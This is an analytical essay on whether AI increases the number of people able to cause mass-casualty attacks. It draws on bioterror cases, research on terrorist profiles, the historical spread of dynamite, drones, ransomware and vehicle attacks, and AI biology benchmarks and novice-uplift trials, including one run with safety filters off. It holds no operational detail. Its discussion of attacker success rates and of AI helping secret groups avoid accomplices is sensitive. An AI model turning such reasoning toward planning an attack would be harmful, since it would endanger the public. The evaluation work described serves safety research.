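The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone in sending them. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder in the laboratory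 without anyone noticing.

The FBI believed that Ivins sent the anthrax letters to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on. If so, the person with the most relevant skill in any of these cases used it to send a handful of letters. He had much of the ability that Aum lacked, but did not share its wish to end the world. The first letters told whoever opened them to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. If the FBI was wrong, somebody else had the skill, and nobody knows what that person wanted or why the letters stopped.

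### Two recent ricin cases

In November 2025, acting on a tip-off, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad whom they accused of making the toxin ricin. He lived with his parents in a rented flat and ran a small restaurant. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) reports that he had not finished making the poison and that the police did not know how he meant to use it. Two other men had scouted locations in three cities. Neither of them knew the doctor, although police say all three worked for Islamic State's Afghan branch.

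Indian prosecutors charged the three in May 2026 with conspiring to poison people in public places, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the charges. Even a conviction would not show that the plotters were close to killing thousands of people, since nobody has ever killed on that scale with ricin. The doctor was also carrying three pistols when the police stopped him, so he had a simpler way to kill if the poison failed.

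In the other case, a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man in the autumn of 2026 for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He had already been convicted of a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). Even if the charge is true, possession alone is weak evidence of what he wanted to do with the ricin.

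### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thinks we should expect failures like Aum's. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues from the history of the American and Soviet programmes that the right information and expertise do not guarantee a working weapon. Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies the argument to AI.

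Scientists at a Russian institute designed a Soviet anthrax weapon, then sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff needed five years to produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of testing. If state-backed professionals had this much trouble following written instructions, a lone amateur should have far more.

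Her explanation is that some of the missing knowledge was held by individual scientists, who may not have known which of their habits mattered, and some by a team as a whole, so it disappeared when the team broke up. How an organisation runs its work can also help or hinder learning, and secret programmes tend to learn poorly because they are trying to avoid detection. She argues that AI can supply instructions, but that a novice cannot tell which of them are wrong, and that even correct instructions do not give anyone laboratory skills.

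She also objects to studies that cover only one stage of the work, usually the design of the agent, and leave out the stages that must follow. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has four stages and an amateur has a 20% chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A tool that raises the chance to 80% at one stage makes success four times as likely, but the overall chance is still only 0.64%. A tool that does the same at every stage raises the overall chance to 41%.

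Her argument is therefore a good reason to doubt alarming results about a single stage, but a weaker reason to feel safe from a tool that helps with every stage. Such a tool would also have to help with planning and carrying out the attack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that these steps are less well understood than the laboratory work.

Brent and McKelvey think people overrate tacit knowledge. Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who killed 77 people in July 2011. Working alone, he taught himself enough chemistry to make the explosive for a large bomb. They use his case, along with past efforts to write down how to make viruses, to argue that most of what a technical project needs to succeed can be put into words. If so, a language model can pass it on. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a virology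 task, though this doesn't show whether novices can use such guidance in a laboratory.

Breivik's case shows that difficult technical work doesn't always take a team. But he succeeded in chemistry, where Aum also succeeded and where Danzig expected a trained person to manage with a recipe, so his case doesn't settle the disagreement about biology. We also know about Breivik because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the amateurs who tried something similar and gave up or blew themselves up. According to Bleek, Breivik's manifesto recommended biological weapons, especially anthrax, but there is no evidence that he obtained any. His bomb killed eight people, and he shot dead another 69.

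Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases probably overstate how hard it would be to start a single outbreak, though they don't show by how much. The Soviet Union wanted weapons that an army could stockpile, and someone starting a single outbreak would not need that.

The two sides also differ on how much AI could help a secret group. Aum's leaders had to choose between recruiting people with more skills and keeping their secret. An AI model that gave good technical advice would make that choice easier, because consulting it does not involve another person who might talk, although the company running the model might notice. It would help much less with the skills Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, which people learn by working side by side.

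### How much a few failures can prove

Lack of capability clearly held back Aum's biologists and al-Qaeda's nuclear ambitions. In both cases the intent was strong and lasted for years, so an easier method could have led to many more deaths. It is harder to say what would have happened with Aum's sarin plant or al-Qaeda's anthrax laboratory if the police and the American army had not intervened, but greater skill might have let either group finish before they did. The Rajneeshees and the sender of the anthrax letters apparently did not want mass death, so more capability might have changed little.

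That leaves very few cases from which to estimate the chance of success. Aum, al-Qaeda and RISE all wanted deaths on the scale of a catastrophe, and all three failed. RISE was a Chicago group that hoped to repopulate the Earth, and its own recruits reported it to the police in 1972. If each group had the same chance *s* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all three would fail is (1 − *s*)³. This stays above 5% until *s* reaches 63%, so three failures are compatible with a success rate above one in two. Counting each of Aum's biological releases separately would not help much, because they probably all failed for the same reason.

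The list of cases also leaves out failures that stayed secret, so the true success rate would be lower than it appears from the list. It leaves out people who wanted mass death but thought it too hard to attempt, and there is no way to tell from these cases how many of them there are.

Experts have drawn too much from a few cases before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Tokyo attack, several senior public figures and political scientists in the United States predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. Some 25 years later, nothing on the scale they feared had happened. But Aum's failures don't show that such groups are harmless either. Danzig, quoted in CNAS (2011), compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but "some chambers are loaded". His team thought that anyone who had assessed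 Aum from partial information at the time would probably have got it wrong, because the cult's poisons did not work in 1993 but by the following summer it had killed people with sarin.

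## Are the people who want mass death less able to cause it?

Aum Shinrikyo's biologists wanted to cause mass death but lacked the skill. The sender of the anthrax letters had the skill but apparently didn't want mass death. In January 2026 Amodei argued that people often have the ability or the motive without the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. The loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated, and Amodei fears that AI will end this correlation by making the loner as capable as a trained virologist.

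If the correlation between ability and intent (the covariance term in the formula for attempts) is negative, newcomers to the able group are on average more inclined to attack than its existing members, and if it is positive, they are less inclined. Suppose AI doubles the size of an able group. If the newcomers are five times as inclined to attack as the existing members, the number of attempts rises sixfold. If they are a fifth as inclined, it rises by only 20%.

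But the first newcomers able to cause mass death will probably be people who were nearly able to already, such as science graduates. They will not be a random sample of everyone else, and they have more in common with biologists than with Amodei's loner.

Righetti assumes the opposite, that more capable people are more likely to try. He gives biologists with doctorates ten times the attempt rate of science and engineering graduates. But there are far more graduates, so if all of his 150,000 biologists and 20 million graduates were able to cause mass death, the graduates would make about 13 times as many attempts.

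### Educated terrorists

Research on terrorists' education seems to contradict Amodei. The economist Alan Krueger and the historian Jitka Malečková argued in 2003 that better-educated people are generally more likely to take part in terrorism. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Roots of Terrorism*, 33% of the Hezbollah militants they studied had been to high school, compared with 23% of the population. The gap was wider in a comparison of 48 Palestinian suicide bombers with 18,803 other Palestinians. Almost 60% of the bombers had education beyond high school, compared with less than 15% of the population (The Wilson Quarterly, 2008).

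Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, gathered information on 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education they could trace, 69% had gone on to higher education, compared with an enrolment rate of about 12% in the Arab world in the 1980s. Of the 178 whose subject they knew, 44% had studied engineering, although engineers made up about 18% of male students in the countries concerned.

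Amodei replies in a footnote that if an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed at it will have great ability, whatever the correlation between ability and wanting to attack in the wider population. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of a million have the necessary skill, and that one of them wants to attack, as do 990 of the other 990,000. A skilled person is only a tenth as likely as an unskilled one to want to attack, but any successful attacker will be skilled.

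His reply would work for an epidemic, but it doesn't explain the number of engineers. Gambetta and Hertog point out that most terrorist attacks have used fairly simple technology and that a few specialists usually make the bombs. They found no evidence that groups chose recruits for their technical skills. In Hamas, many engineers held senior management positions unrelated to engineering.

*The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) offers an explanation more consistent with Amodei's view. In its model, people with low ability or little education are the most likely to volunteer for a terrorist organisation, but the organisation picks the best of them, so its members can be well educated even though its volunteers generally are not. There is some evidence of such selection. Gambetta and Hertog report that al-Qaeda's founding rules described a college degree as ideal for members, and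 that a jihadist training manual listed patience and intelligence among the traits recruiters wanted. If this is how groups recruit, the volunteers they turn away are among the people AI might make able to cause mass death. But the model shows only that ability and the desire to cause mass death could be negatively correlated even when terrorists are well educated. It doesn't establish that they are.

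The comparison group also matters. People who take part in politics of any kind tend to be better off than those who don't. *Who Becomes a Terrorist?* (2011) argues that among the politically active, those who turn to violence may have lower status than those who stay peaceful, because they have less to give up. Gambetta and Hertog's figures for people with elite degrees fit this only in part, since engineers have high status in the Islamic world but often joined violent groups. Graduates in medicine, pharmacology and science outnumbered engineers by 88 to 59 in the non-violent Islamist groups they examined, while engineers outnumbered those graduates by 78 to 23 in the violent groups. So the people whose training is closest to what causing an epidemic would require seem less drawn to violence than engineers.

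Some evidence also supports Amodei's idea that skilled people hold back because they have a lot to lose. The Economist's *Exploding misconceptions* reports a study of all Palestinian suicide attackers between 2000 and 2006, which found that the average attacker was more skilled when the economy was weak. The researchers think high unemployment lets groups recruit more educated people. Gambetta and Hertog likewise blame the engineers' radicalism partly on frustrated ambitions, along with a mindset that dislikes ambiguity. A degree may therefore protect against violence only while it leads to a good career, and today's biologists could become less restrained if many of them lost their jobs.

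But a good career does not always prevent mass murder. Righetti's figures imply that airline pilots commit murder-suicide in the air about four times as often, per person, as Americans commit mass shootings. The comparison is rough because it includes only six crashes and a pilot needs no preparation. Still, pilots have careers to lose, and nothing in these figures suggests that they are much safer than other people with the means to kill.

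### Lone actors

Amodei worries most about loners, who don't have to impress a recruiter. Gambetta and Hertog also studied 265 Islamist extremists who carried out or plotted attacks in the West, and could confirm university attendance for only 12.5% of them. The equivalent figure for their Muslim-world sample was 48.5%, counting anyone whose education they couldn't trace as not having attended. Right-wing extremists in Western countries also generally had little education. Many of these people belonged to groups, but groups in the West evidently attracted fewer graduates.

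*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 people who answered an online survey. The terrorists were less likely to have been to university and more likely to be unemployed, to have criminal convictions and to show low self-control. But they were also more likely to have military experience, which could make some of them more capable.

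The survey sample was a poor match for the terrorists. More than half its members had degrees and 55% were women, whereas nearly 98% of the terrorists were men. The researchers got their information about the terrorists from court papers and news reports, but asked the survey participants about themselves. That may be why the participants seemed to have more money troubles and relationship problems than the terrorists did.

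Studies of mental illness point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone actors with 448 members of terrorist groups. The odds of a history of mental illness were 13.5 times as high for the lone actors, according to *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*. Yet *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, which pools many studies, finds that lone actors' rates are broadly in line with the general population's. The large gap between lone actors and group members may exist mostly because groups turn away people who seem unstable. Particular illnesses may still be more common among lone actors than in the general population. *Radicalisation in adolescents* cites a rate of 8% for schizophrenia, which is well above the general rate. A diagnosis is also a poor measure of ability, since many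 people with a mental illness can carry out a difficult project.

Lone actors' carelessness about secrecy is better evidence of incompetence. The British defence think tank RUSI (2016) built a database of 120 lone actors across Europe and found that they had often announced their intent. In Gill's sample of 119, family or friends knew of the specific intent in 64% of cases. Bart Schuurman and his colleagues found that only 26% revealed specific intentions, according to Righetti, so the figure depends heavily on what researchers count as revealing intent.

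A leak stops an attack only if somebody reports it and the police act. Righetti cites a study in which lone actors averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 for members of groups. The lone actors may have done little that was illegal for most of that time. Still, someone who leaks their plans could have more than enough time for a project that takes months.

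Lone actors do appear to be less educated and less disciplined than people with the skills to start an epidemic, which supports Amodei. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* found that attacks by individuals have become more prominent there while group attacks have declined, so lone actors also matter more than they used to. But hardly any of the people in these samples tried to kill thousands, and the few who would want to might be either more or less capable than other lone actors.

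### Patience

A person who cannot stick to a difficult task for months cannot complete it, however good the instructions. Patience is therefore part of ability, and AI may change it less than any other part.

Righetti estimates that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the work takes twice as long. Of those who last one month, about 1/*t* would therefore still be working after *t* months. Suppose an attack takes a year, and AI guarantees success to anyone who works on it that long but does not shorten the work. At most about eight in every 100 people who last a month could succeed. If AI also cut the work to three months, up to about 33 could. Teaching people the skills would therefore do much less to break Amodei's correlation if the work remained slow.

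The evidence for these percentages is thin. Rose Hadshar's reading of past bomb plots and biological cases suggests that 46% to 58% of plotters kept going for three months and 5% to 45% for a year. The specialists and forecasters Righetti surveyed expected less persistence, with about 35% lasting three months and 5% a year. As a check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Case studies probably overstate persistence, because someone who gives up after a few weeks rarely leaves a record.

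The same survey suggests who could succeed without further help from AI. The median estimates of a science or engineering graduate's chance of making a virus in a laboratory were 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Allowing for dropouts, Righetti calculates that 63% of the graduates' successes would come from people who worked for at least a year. He concludes that AI would greatly increase the total number of successes only if it helped those who now give up after three to six months.

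Righetti assumes that experts and novices are equally persistent. That may overestimate novices' persistence, since biologists who expect to succeed have more reason to keep going, and low self-control is common among lone actors. If so, AI that supplied only knowledge would leave many of Amodei's loners unable to act.

But some violent loners are patient. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. In 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Britain's prime minister described such attackers as "fixated on violence for its own sake", but *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* notes that this one had planned meticulously. He used a knife, though he admitted in court that he had also made ricin.

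### Whether one person is enough

Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that disturbed people may have neither the patience for a biological attack nor any interest in one. He replies that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once".

The strength of this reply depends on how many people are able to act. At Righetti's rate for biologists, 0.3 attempts per million people a year, there is an even chance of at least one attempt within ten years if about 230,000 people are able to act. At his rate for people without a science degree, 0.01 per million, it takes about 7 million. If one attempt in ten succeeded, an even chance of a catastrophe in that period would require ten times as many people in each case.

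The reply also assumes that people choose independently, but some reasons to hold back, such as the risk of infection, apply to nearly all of them. Amodei suggests that biological attacks don't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. If such reasons deter almost everybody, another million capable people may not produce a single attempt.

Amodei's account of fads in murder answers the objection better than "once" does. He writes that serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings became more common in later decades as serial killing declined. He knows of no technological change that would explain the shift, and thinks killers were copying one another. If so, violent people can ignore an available method for years, as the objection predicts, and then many of them can take it up at about the same time. The current lack of interest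 in biological weapons is therefore real protection, but it could disappear much faster than governments could reduce the number of people able to use them.

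## What happened when earlier means of violence became widely available?

If the number of people able to act matters, attacks should become more common when a means of violence spreads, even if the harm it does was already possible. Dynamite, armed drones and rented ransomware each enabled many more people to cause an existing kind of harm. Vehicle attacks are a useful comparison because almost anyone with a car could have driven into a crowd for decades before many people did.

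When attacks with a new weapon increase, the weapon may have enabled people who could not have attacked before. It may also have let existing attackers do more harm each time. Or existing attackers may have switched to it from another method, which is called *substitution* and leaves the total number of attacks unchanged. Only the arrival of new attackers is direct evidence that the number of capable actors matters.

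### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, but political bombings had happened before then. In 1858, Italian nationalists threw three bombs at Napoleon III's carriage in Paris, killing eight people and wounding 156, according to *Radical Warfare's First "Superweapon"* (Crossland, 2021).

In *Power to the People*, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that dynamite set off the first wave of modern terrorism because so many people could get it. She contrasts "closed" technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments can keep to themselves, with "open" ones that anybody can buy, copy and adapt. Nobel tried to control dynamite through patents and his own factories, but imitators soon produced as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict a product that railways and mines relied on, according to a discussion of the book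 by Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*.

*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports that Cronin counted 1,291 bombings, the vast majority of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. We would expect this pattern if a lack of explosives had been holding attackers back. But 150 miles is a long way. Manufacturers also had good reason to build near mines and industrial towns, where labour disputes were common, so unrest alone could have produced much the same pattern.

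The attacks killed fewer people than their reputation suggests. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, calculated that anarchists killed at least 160 people outside Russia between 1880 and 1914 with bombs, guns and daggers. *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* (2015) puts the figure at more than 220 over a slightly longer period, or about six deaths a year, including attacks blamed on anarchists, perhaps wrongly.

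Russia was far more violent, with 4,000 political murders in 1906 and 1907 alone. One historian estimates that anarchists committed at least half of them. Russian revolutionaries had used dynamite to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, but the huge rise in killings came about 25 years later, when the 1905 revolution caused the state to lose control for a time.

Dynamite did not clearly make each attack deadlier either. Irish republicans bombed Clerkenwell Prison in London with gunpowder in 1867, as Overland notes, and used dynamite in their campaign of 1881 to 1885. According to Wikipedia's *List of terrorist incidents*, the single gunpowder bomb killed 12 people and injured 120, while the whole dynamite campaign injured 98 and killed only three of the bombers. In 1893 an anarchist in Barcelona killed at least 30 people with the type of bomb the Italians had used in 1858.

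Anarchists often used these older bombs when they could not get dynamite, so some dynamite attacks would probably have happened without it. They also used blades and guns, with which anarchists or former anarchists assassinated seven monarchs, presidents and other leaders between 1894 and 1912. Nobody can say how much of the bombing replaced attacks by other means, because most terrorism datasets go back only to the 1970s (Tschantret, 2019, *The old terrorism*).

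Historians also disagree about what ended the wave. Britain regulated the sale of dynamite in 1875, according to The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert*, and passed a law against the criminal use of explosives in 1883. Germany, Austria and Belgium followed by 1886. Although the 1890s were much more violent than the 1880s, Cronin credits regulation with reducing bombings in Europe. She contrasts Europe with the United States, which failed to regulate explosives and where anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934.

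Jensen puts more weight on politics. In Italy and France, legal unions and strikes gave discontented workers another outlet, and anarchist violence declined. Spain passed special laws against anarchists, but its police tortured prisoners and the attacks continued. Good police intelligence helped in Britain and Italy, while harsh repression often provoked revenge.

Buenos Aires is good evidence for Jensen's view. It had at least 10,000 anarchists, probably more than any other city in the world, and perhaps 5,000 to 6,000 of them were Italian. Yet Italian emigration to Argentina produced only one clear case of a terrorist before the First World War, a man who blew himself up in Barcelona. Dynamite made bombing easier for people who already wanted to do it, but where people lived heavily influenced how many wanted to.

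### Armed drones

States had armed drones first, and the earliest non-state users had help from states. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* describes how Hezbollah and Hamas pioneered the use of drones by non-state groups, and how other groups learned from them. In 2006 Hezbollah launched three armed drones at Israel, and Israeli fighter jets intercepted all three. Haugstvedt's *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (2024) found no other drone attack by a non-state group until 2014, but recorded 1,122 by the end of 2023.

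Meanwhile, small drones had become an ordinary consumer product, but a few armed groups that were already at war carried out most of the attacks. The Houthis in Yemen carried out 431 and Islamic State 257, together 61% of the total. More than 91% of the attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa. Fewer than 100 took place in the rest of the world over 18 years, about half of them in Mexico and Myanmar. Most drone owners have no explosives, so they are not fully able to attack, but hardly any seem to have tried.

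Armed drones are still spreading to new groups. African insurgents carried out nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, according to ADF Magazine, and two groups carried out more than half of them. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes how groups on the continent went from using drones for reconnaissance to attacking with them. These groups were already violent, so the spread of drones has mostly given existing fighters another weapon rather than creating new fighters.

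The average drone attack kills few people. Haugstvedt found 494 deaths in the 623 attacks for which he had a figure, or 0.79 per attack. Two attacks that also involved missiles caused at least 200 of those deaths, and without them the average falls below 0.5. Half of all attacks were on military targets, and he concludes that the groups were not trying to cause mass casualties. Drones can be very useful to an armed group without killing many people. In 2017, according to Hammes, Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and nearly halted Iraqi military movement.

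Some of these attacks must have replaced rocket or mortar attacks, but Haugstvedt does not estimate how many. In many cases, groups used drones alongside rockets or missiles, not in place of them.

Defenders have become better at stopping drones, but attacks have not become rarer. In the data up to 2023, defenders intercepted 37% of attacks, compared with 21% in the version of the dataset published in 2020. Attacks peaked in 2017, when Islamic State was defending Mosul and Raqqa, and then fell. The group lost both cities that year, which probably explains the decline better than improved defences do. Attacks reached a new high of 265 in 2023, according to Aletihad, as Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and other groups with ties to Iran stepped up their attacks.

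### Ransomware as a service

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Under *ransomware as a service*, developers rent the software to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the ransom with the developers. People can therefore carry out ransomware attacks without knowing how to write the software.

The figures up to 2024 mostly predate AI-assisted hacking. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, received 3,075 ransomware reports from financial institutions in the nine years to 2021, and 7,395 in the next three. Ransom payments averaged about $270 million a year in the first period and at least $700 million a year in the second. Incidents rose from about 1,200 in 2022 to 1,512 in 2023, when payments reached a record $1.1 billion. Part of the increase in reports may reflect better reporting, but the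 payments grew too.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, attributed the worldwide record for ransomware payments in 2023 partly to huge growth in the number of attackers. It counted at least 538 new ransomware variants that year, according to IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*. It also pointed to ransomware as a service, in which criminals rent the software, and to attacks on large organisations that could pay $1 million or more. So there were more attackers, and some also did more harm per attack. The count of variants only roughly indicates the number of attackers, since one gang can release several. Cryptocurrency also made ransoms easier to collect, which would have attracted criminals even without software to rent.

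Some affiliates had probably committed other kinds of cybercrime before. If so, part of the rise came from existing criminals switching to ransomware. Attackers can also switch away from it. Chainalysis thinks payments dipped in 2022 partly because the war in Ukraine drew some hackers from extortion into political attacks.

The police had some success against the suppliers. In February 2024 British, American and other agencies took down the website of LockBit, whose ransomware had been the most common in the world the year before. The group was back online within days, but payments to it fell by 79% in the second half of the year, according to TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*. When attackers depend on rented tools, disrupting the supplier can reduce the number of people able to attack, but it would not stop people who have their own copies.

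Total ransomware payments fell by 35% in 2024, to about $814 million. TechTarget reports that Chainalysis credited police action and victims who refused to pay. But the gangs' websites listed more victims than in any previous year. FinCEN's figures for the same year show payments down by a third and incidents down by only 2%, so defenders had made the average attack much less profitable without making attacks much rarer.

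All these counts are unreliable. Gangs invent victims or list the same ones twice, and real victims often play down attacks, according to Gizmodo's *A Lot of People Just Refused to Make Ransomware Payments in 2024*. Payment totals also leave out much of the damage. The casino company MGM paid no ransom after an attack in 2023 but estimated its losses at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

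Even so, ransomware is the best evidence among these cases that the number of people able to cause harm matters. Wanting money is a common motive, so when more people became able to extort it, some were bound to try.

### Vehicle attacks

Cars were widely available for decades before attackers began driving them into crowds often. The Mineta Transportation Institute's summary of *Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019) counts 184 such attacks since 1963, 70% of them since the start of 2014. That is about one a year before 2014 and 22 a year afterwards.

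The number of vehicle attacks per year rose about twentyfold in 2014, while the number of people able to drive did not. If about a billion people could drive, the attempt rate rose from roughly 0.001 to 0.02 per million drivers a year. The earlier rate is probably too low, because there were fewer drivers in the early decades and the list probably misses more of the older attacks. But even if it misses half of the older attacks, the number per year still rose tenfold.

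Promotion by terrorist groups explains only part of the rise in vehicle attacks. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen urged supporters to use vehicles as weapons in 2010, four years before such attacks became common. According to Pandora Report's *Driven to Extremes* (2020), the first surge came in Israel and the West Bank in 2014 and 2015, during a wider wave of Palestinian violence that followed economic decline and setbacks in peace talks. Jihadists, particularly Islamic State supporters, were mainly responsible for the second surge, which began in North America and Western Europe in 2016. The deadliest attack, in Nice that July, killed 86 people.

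Miller and Hayward (2019), in *'I did my bit'*, attribute the rise in vehicle attacks largely to imitation. According to a University of Kent summary, they give mass media and online networks as much weight as terrorist propaganda or tighter security at prominent targets. The role of security suggests that some attackers switched methods, since someone who can't get a bomb into a guarded building may drive into a crowd outside instead. Some would also have used knives or guns if the idea of using a vehicle had never caught on, so the rise in vehicle attacks overstates the rise in violence.

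Cities put up barriers, and vehicle attacks seemed to drop sharply in 2019. Jenkins and Butterworth could not tell whether the barriers had caused the drop or the method had gone out of fashion. It was still in use in December 2024, when a driver killed at least five people at a Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany. Less than two weeks later, another driver hit New Year crowds in New Orleans, where 15 people died, including the attacker. The Week's *Terror on wheels* covers both attacks.

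This history partly supports the motive argument, because for about fifty years an enormous number of people had the means and almost none used them. But it also shows that the rate of attempts can change quickly while the means stay the same, which fits Amodei's account of fads in murder.

The number of people able to attack still mattered, as it did with airline pilots. At the higher rate, 10,000 drivers would have carried out one attack every 4,500 years, while a billion drivers carried out one every two or three weeks.

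### From moderate harm to catastrophe

Ransomware is the strongest evidence that the number of capable actors matters, because being able to rent the software helped bring in new attackers. Dynamite is less clear evidence, because unrest and politics explain much of where and when the bombings happened. Drones mainly show that a weapon can spread quickly among groups that are already fighting. Vehicle attacks show that ideas and motives alone can change the number of attacks, and that such a change is more dangerous when many people are able to attack.

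These cases probably exaggerate how much violence usually follows when a technology spreads. People study dynamite because terrorists used it. Cronin told reviewers that she chose dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle for their outsized effect on political violence, and did not intend her book as a random sample of lethal technologies. She also examined some explosives that failed to catch on with terrorists, but nobody has made a full list of dangerous things that millions of people acquired and hardly anyone misused.

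These attackers also weren't trying to cause mass death. Ransomware gangs want money and need victims who can pay. The Houthis want to win wars and influence governments. Most anarchist assassins wanted to kill a particular ruler, and many bombers wanted publicity or revenge. An engineered epidemic would serve few of these aims, so we can't apply the attempt rate for any of these methods to it.

Defenders also had time to learn, because each attack did limited harm. Britain passed its law on the criminal use of explosives two years into the Irish dynamite campaign. Armies got better at intercepting drones over hundreds of attacks, and companies learned to refuse ransoms after years of paying them. If a single attack could kill more than 10,000 people, the first successful one would cause a catastrophe before defenders could learn from it.

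People have long expected new weapons to give individuals enormous power. In 1853 the German radical Karl Heinzen called for a missile that would let one man kill a few hundred people at once. Dynamite seemed to make something similar possible, and in a 2014 post about his book *The Battle against Anarchist Terrorism*, Jensen compared the public's reaction to it with later reactions to the atomic bomb. Yet one of the worst dynamite attacks, on Wall Street in 1920, killed about 30 people.

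The Kalashnikov has done far more harm. Cronin cites an estimate that it kills a quarter of a million people a year, but those deaths come from a vast number of separate shootings. No weapon has been both as easy to get as dynamite or a rifle and able to kill 10,000 people in one attack, so there is no direct precedent for what would happen if one became available.

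## How far has AI widened the group able to act?

AI adds someone to the group able to cause catastrophe only if a model has the skills an attack requires, the person can put its help into practice, and the person has access to a model that will help. Much of the disagreement about AI and terrorism comes from treating evidence for one of these conditions as evidence for all three. A model can outscore virologists while beginners who use it still fail in the laboratory. Even a model that could teach beginners perfectly would add few people if its developer blocked dangerous requests and nobody else offered a model as good.

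### What models know about biology

In the spring of 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test to probe tacit knowledge, with questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities. Götting told Transformer that the result initially shocked his team. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" because they need long experience to keep so many scattered details in mind, whereas a language model doesn't.

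Each question has between four and ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the correct ones, so random guessing succeeds at most once in 16 tries. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that they scored only 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images, and it places a model released this autumn among the highest scorers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had already concluded in December 2025 that the best models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

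These scores measure how well the model alone answers questions that experts wrote. A beginner has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand.

### What beginners did with AI's help

In the first studies of people using AI, participants mostly wrote plans or answered questions. RAND's 2024 study, which used models from 2023, found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a language model and those of teams with only the internet. Anthropic's later trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable improvements on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, and partly because of these results, the company put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants.

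Their own study had 57 participants, all new to biology. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks for up to 13 hours, with or without models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet. But the models often did better alone than when a beginner was using them, so the participants did not get all the help the models could give.

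*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether such gains carry over to a laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The companies' usual filters against dangerous requests were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use a language model.

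The researchers' main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. The table also shows what people had expected and the results for growing cells, the easiest of these tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
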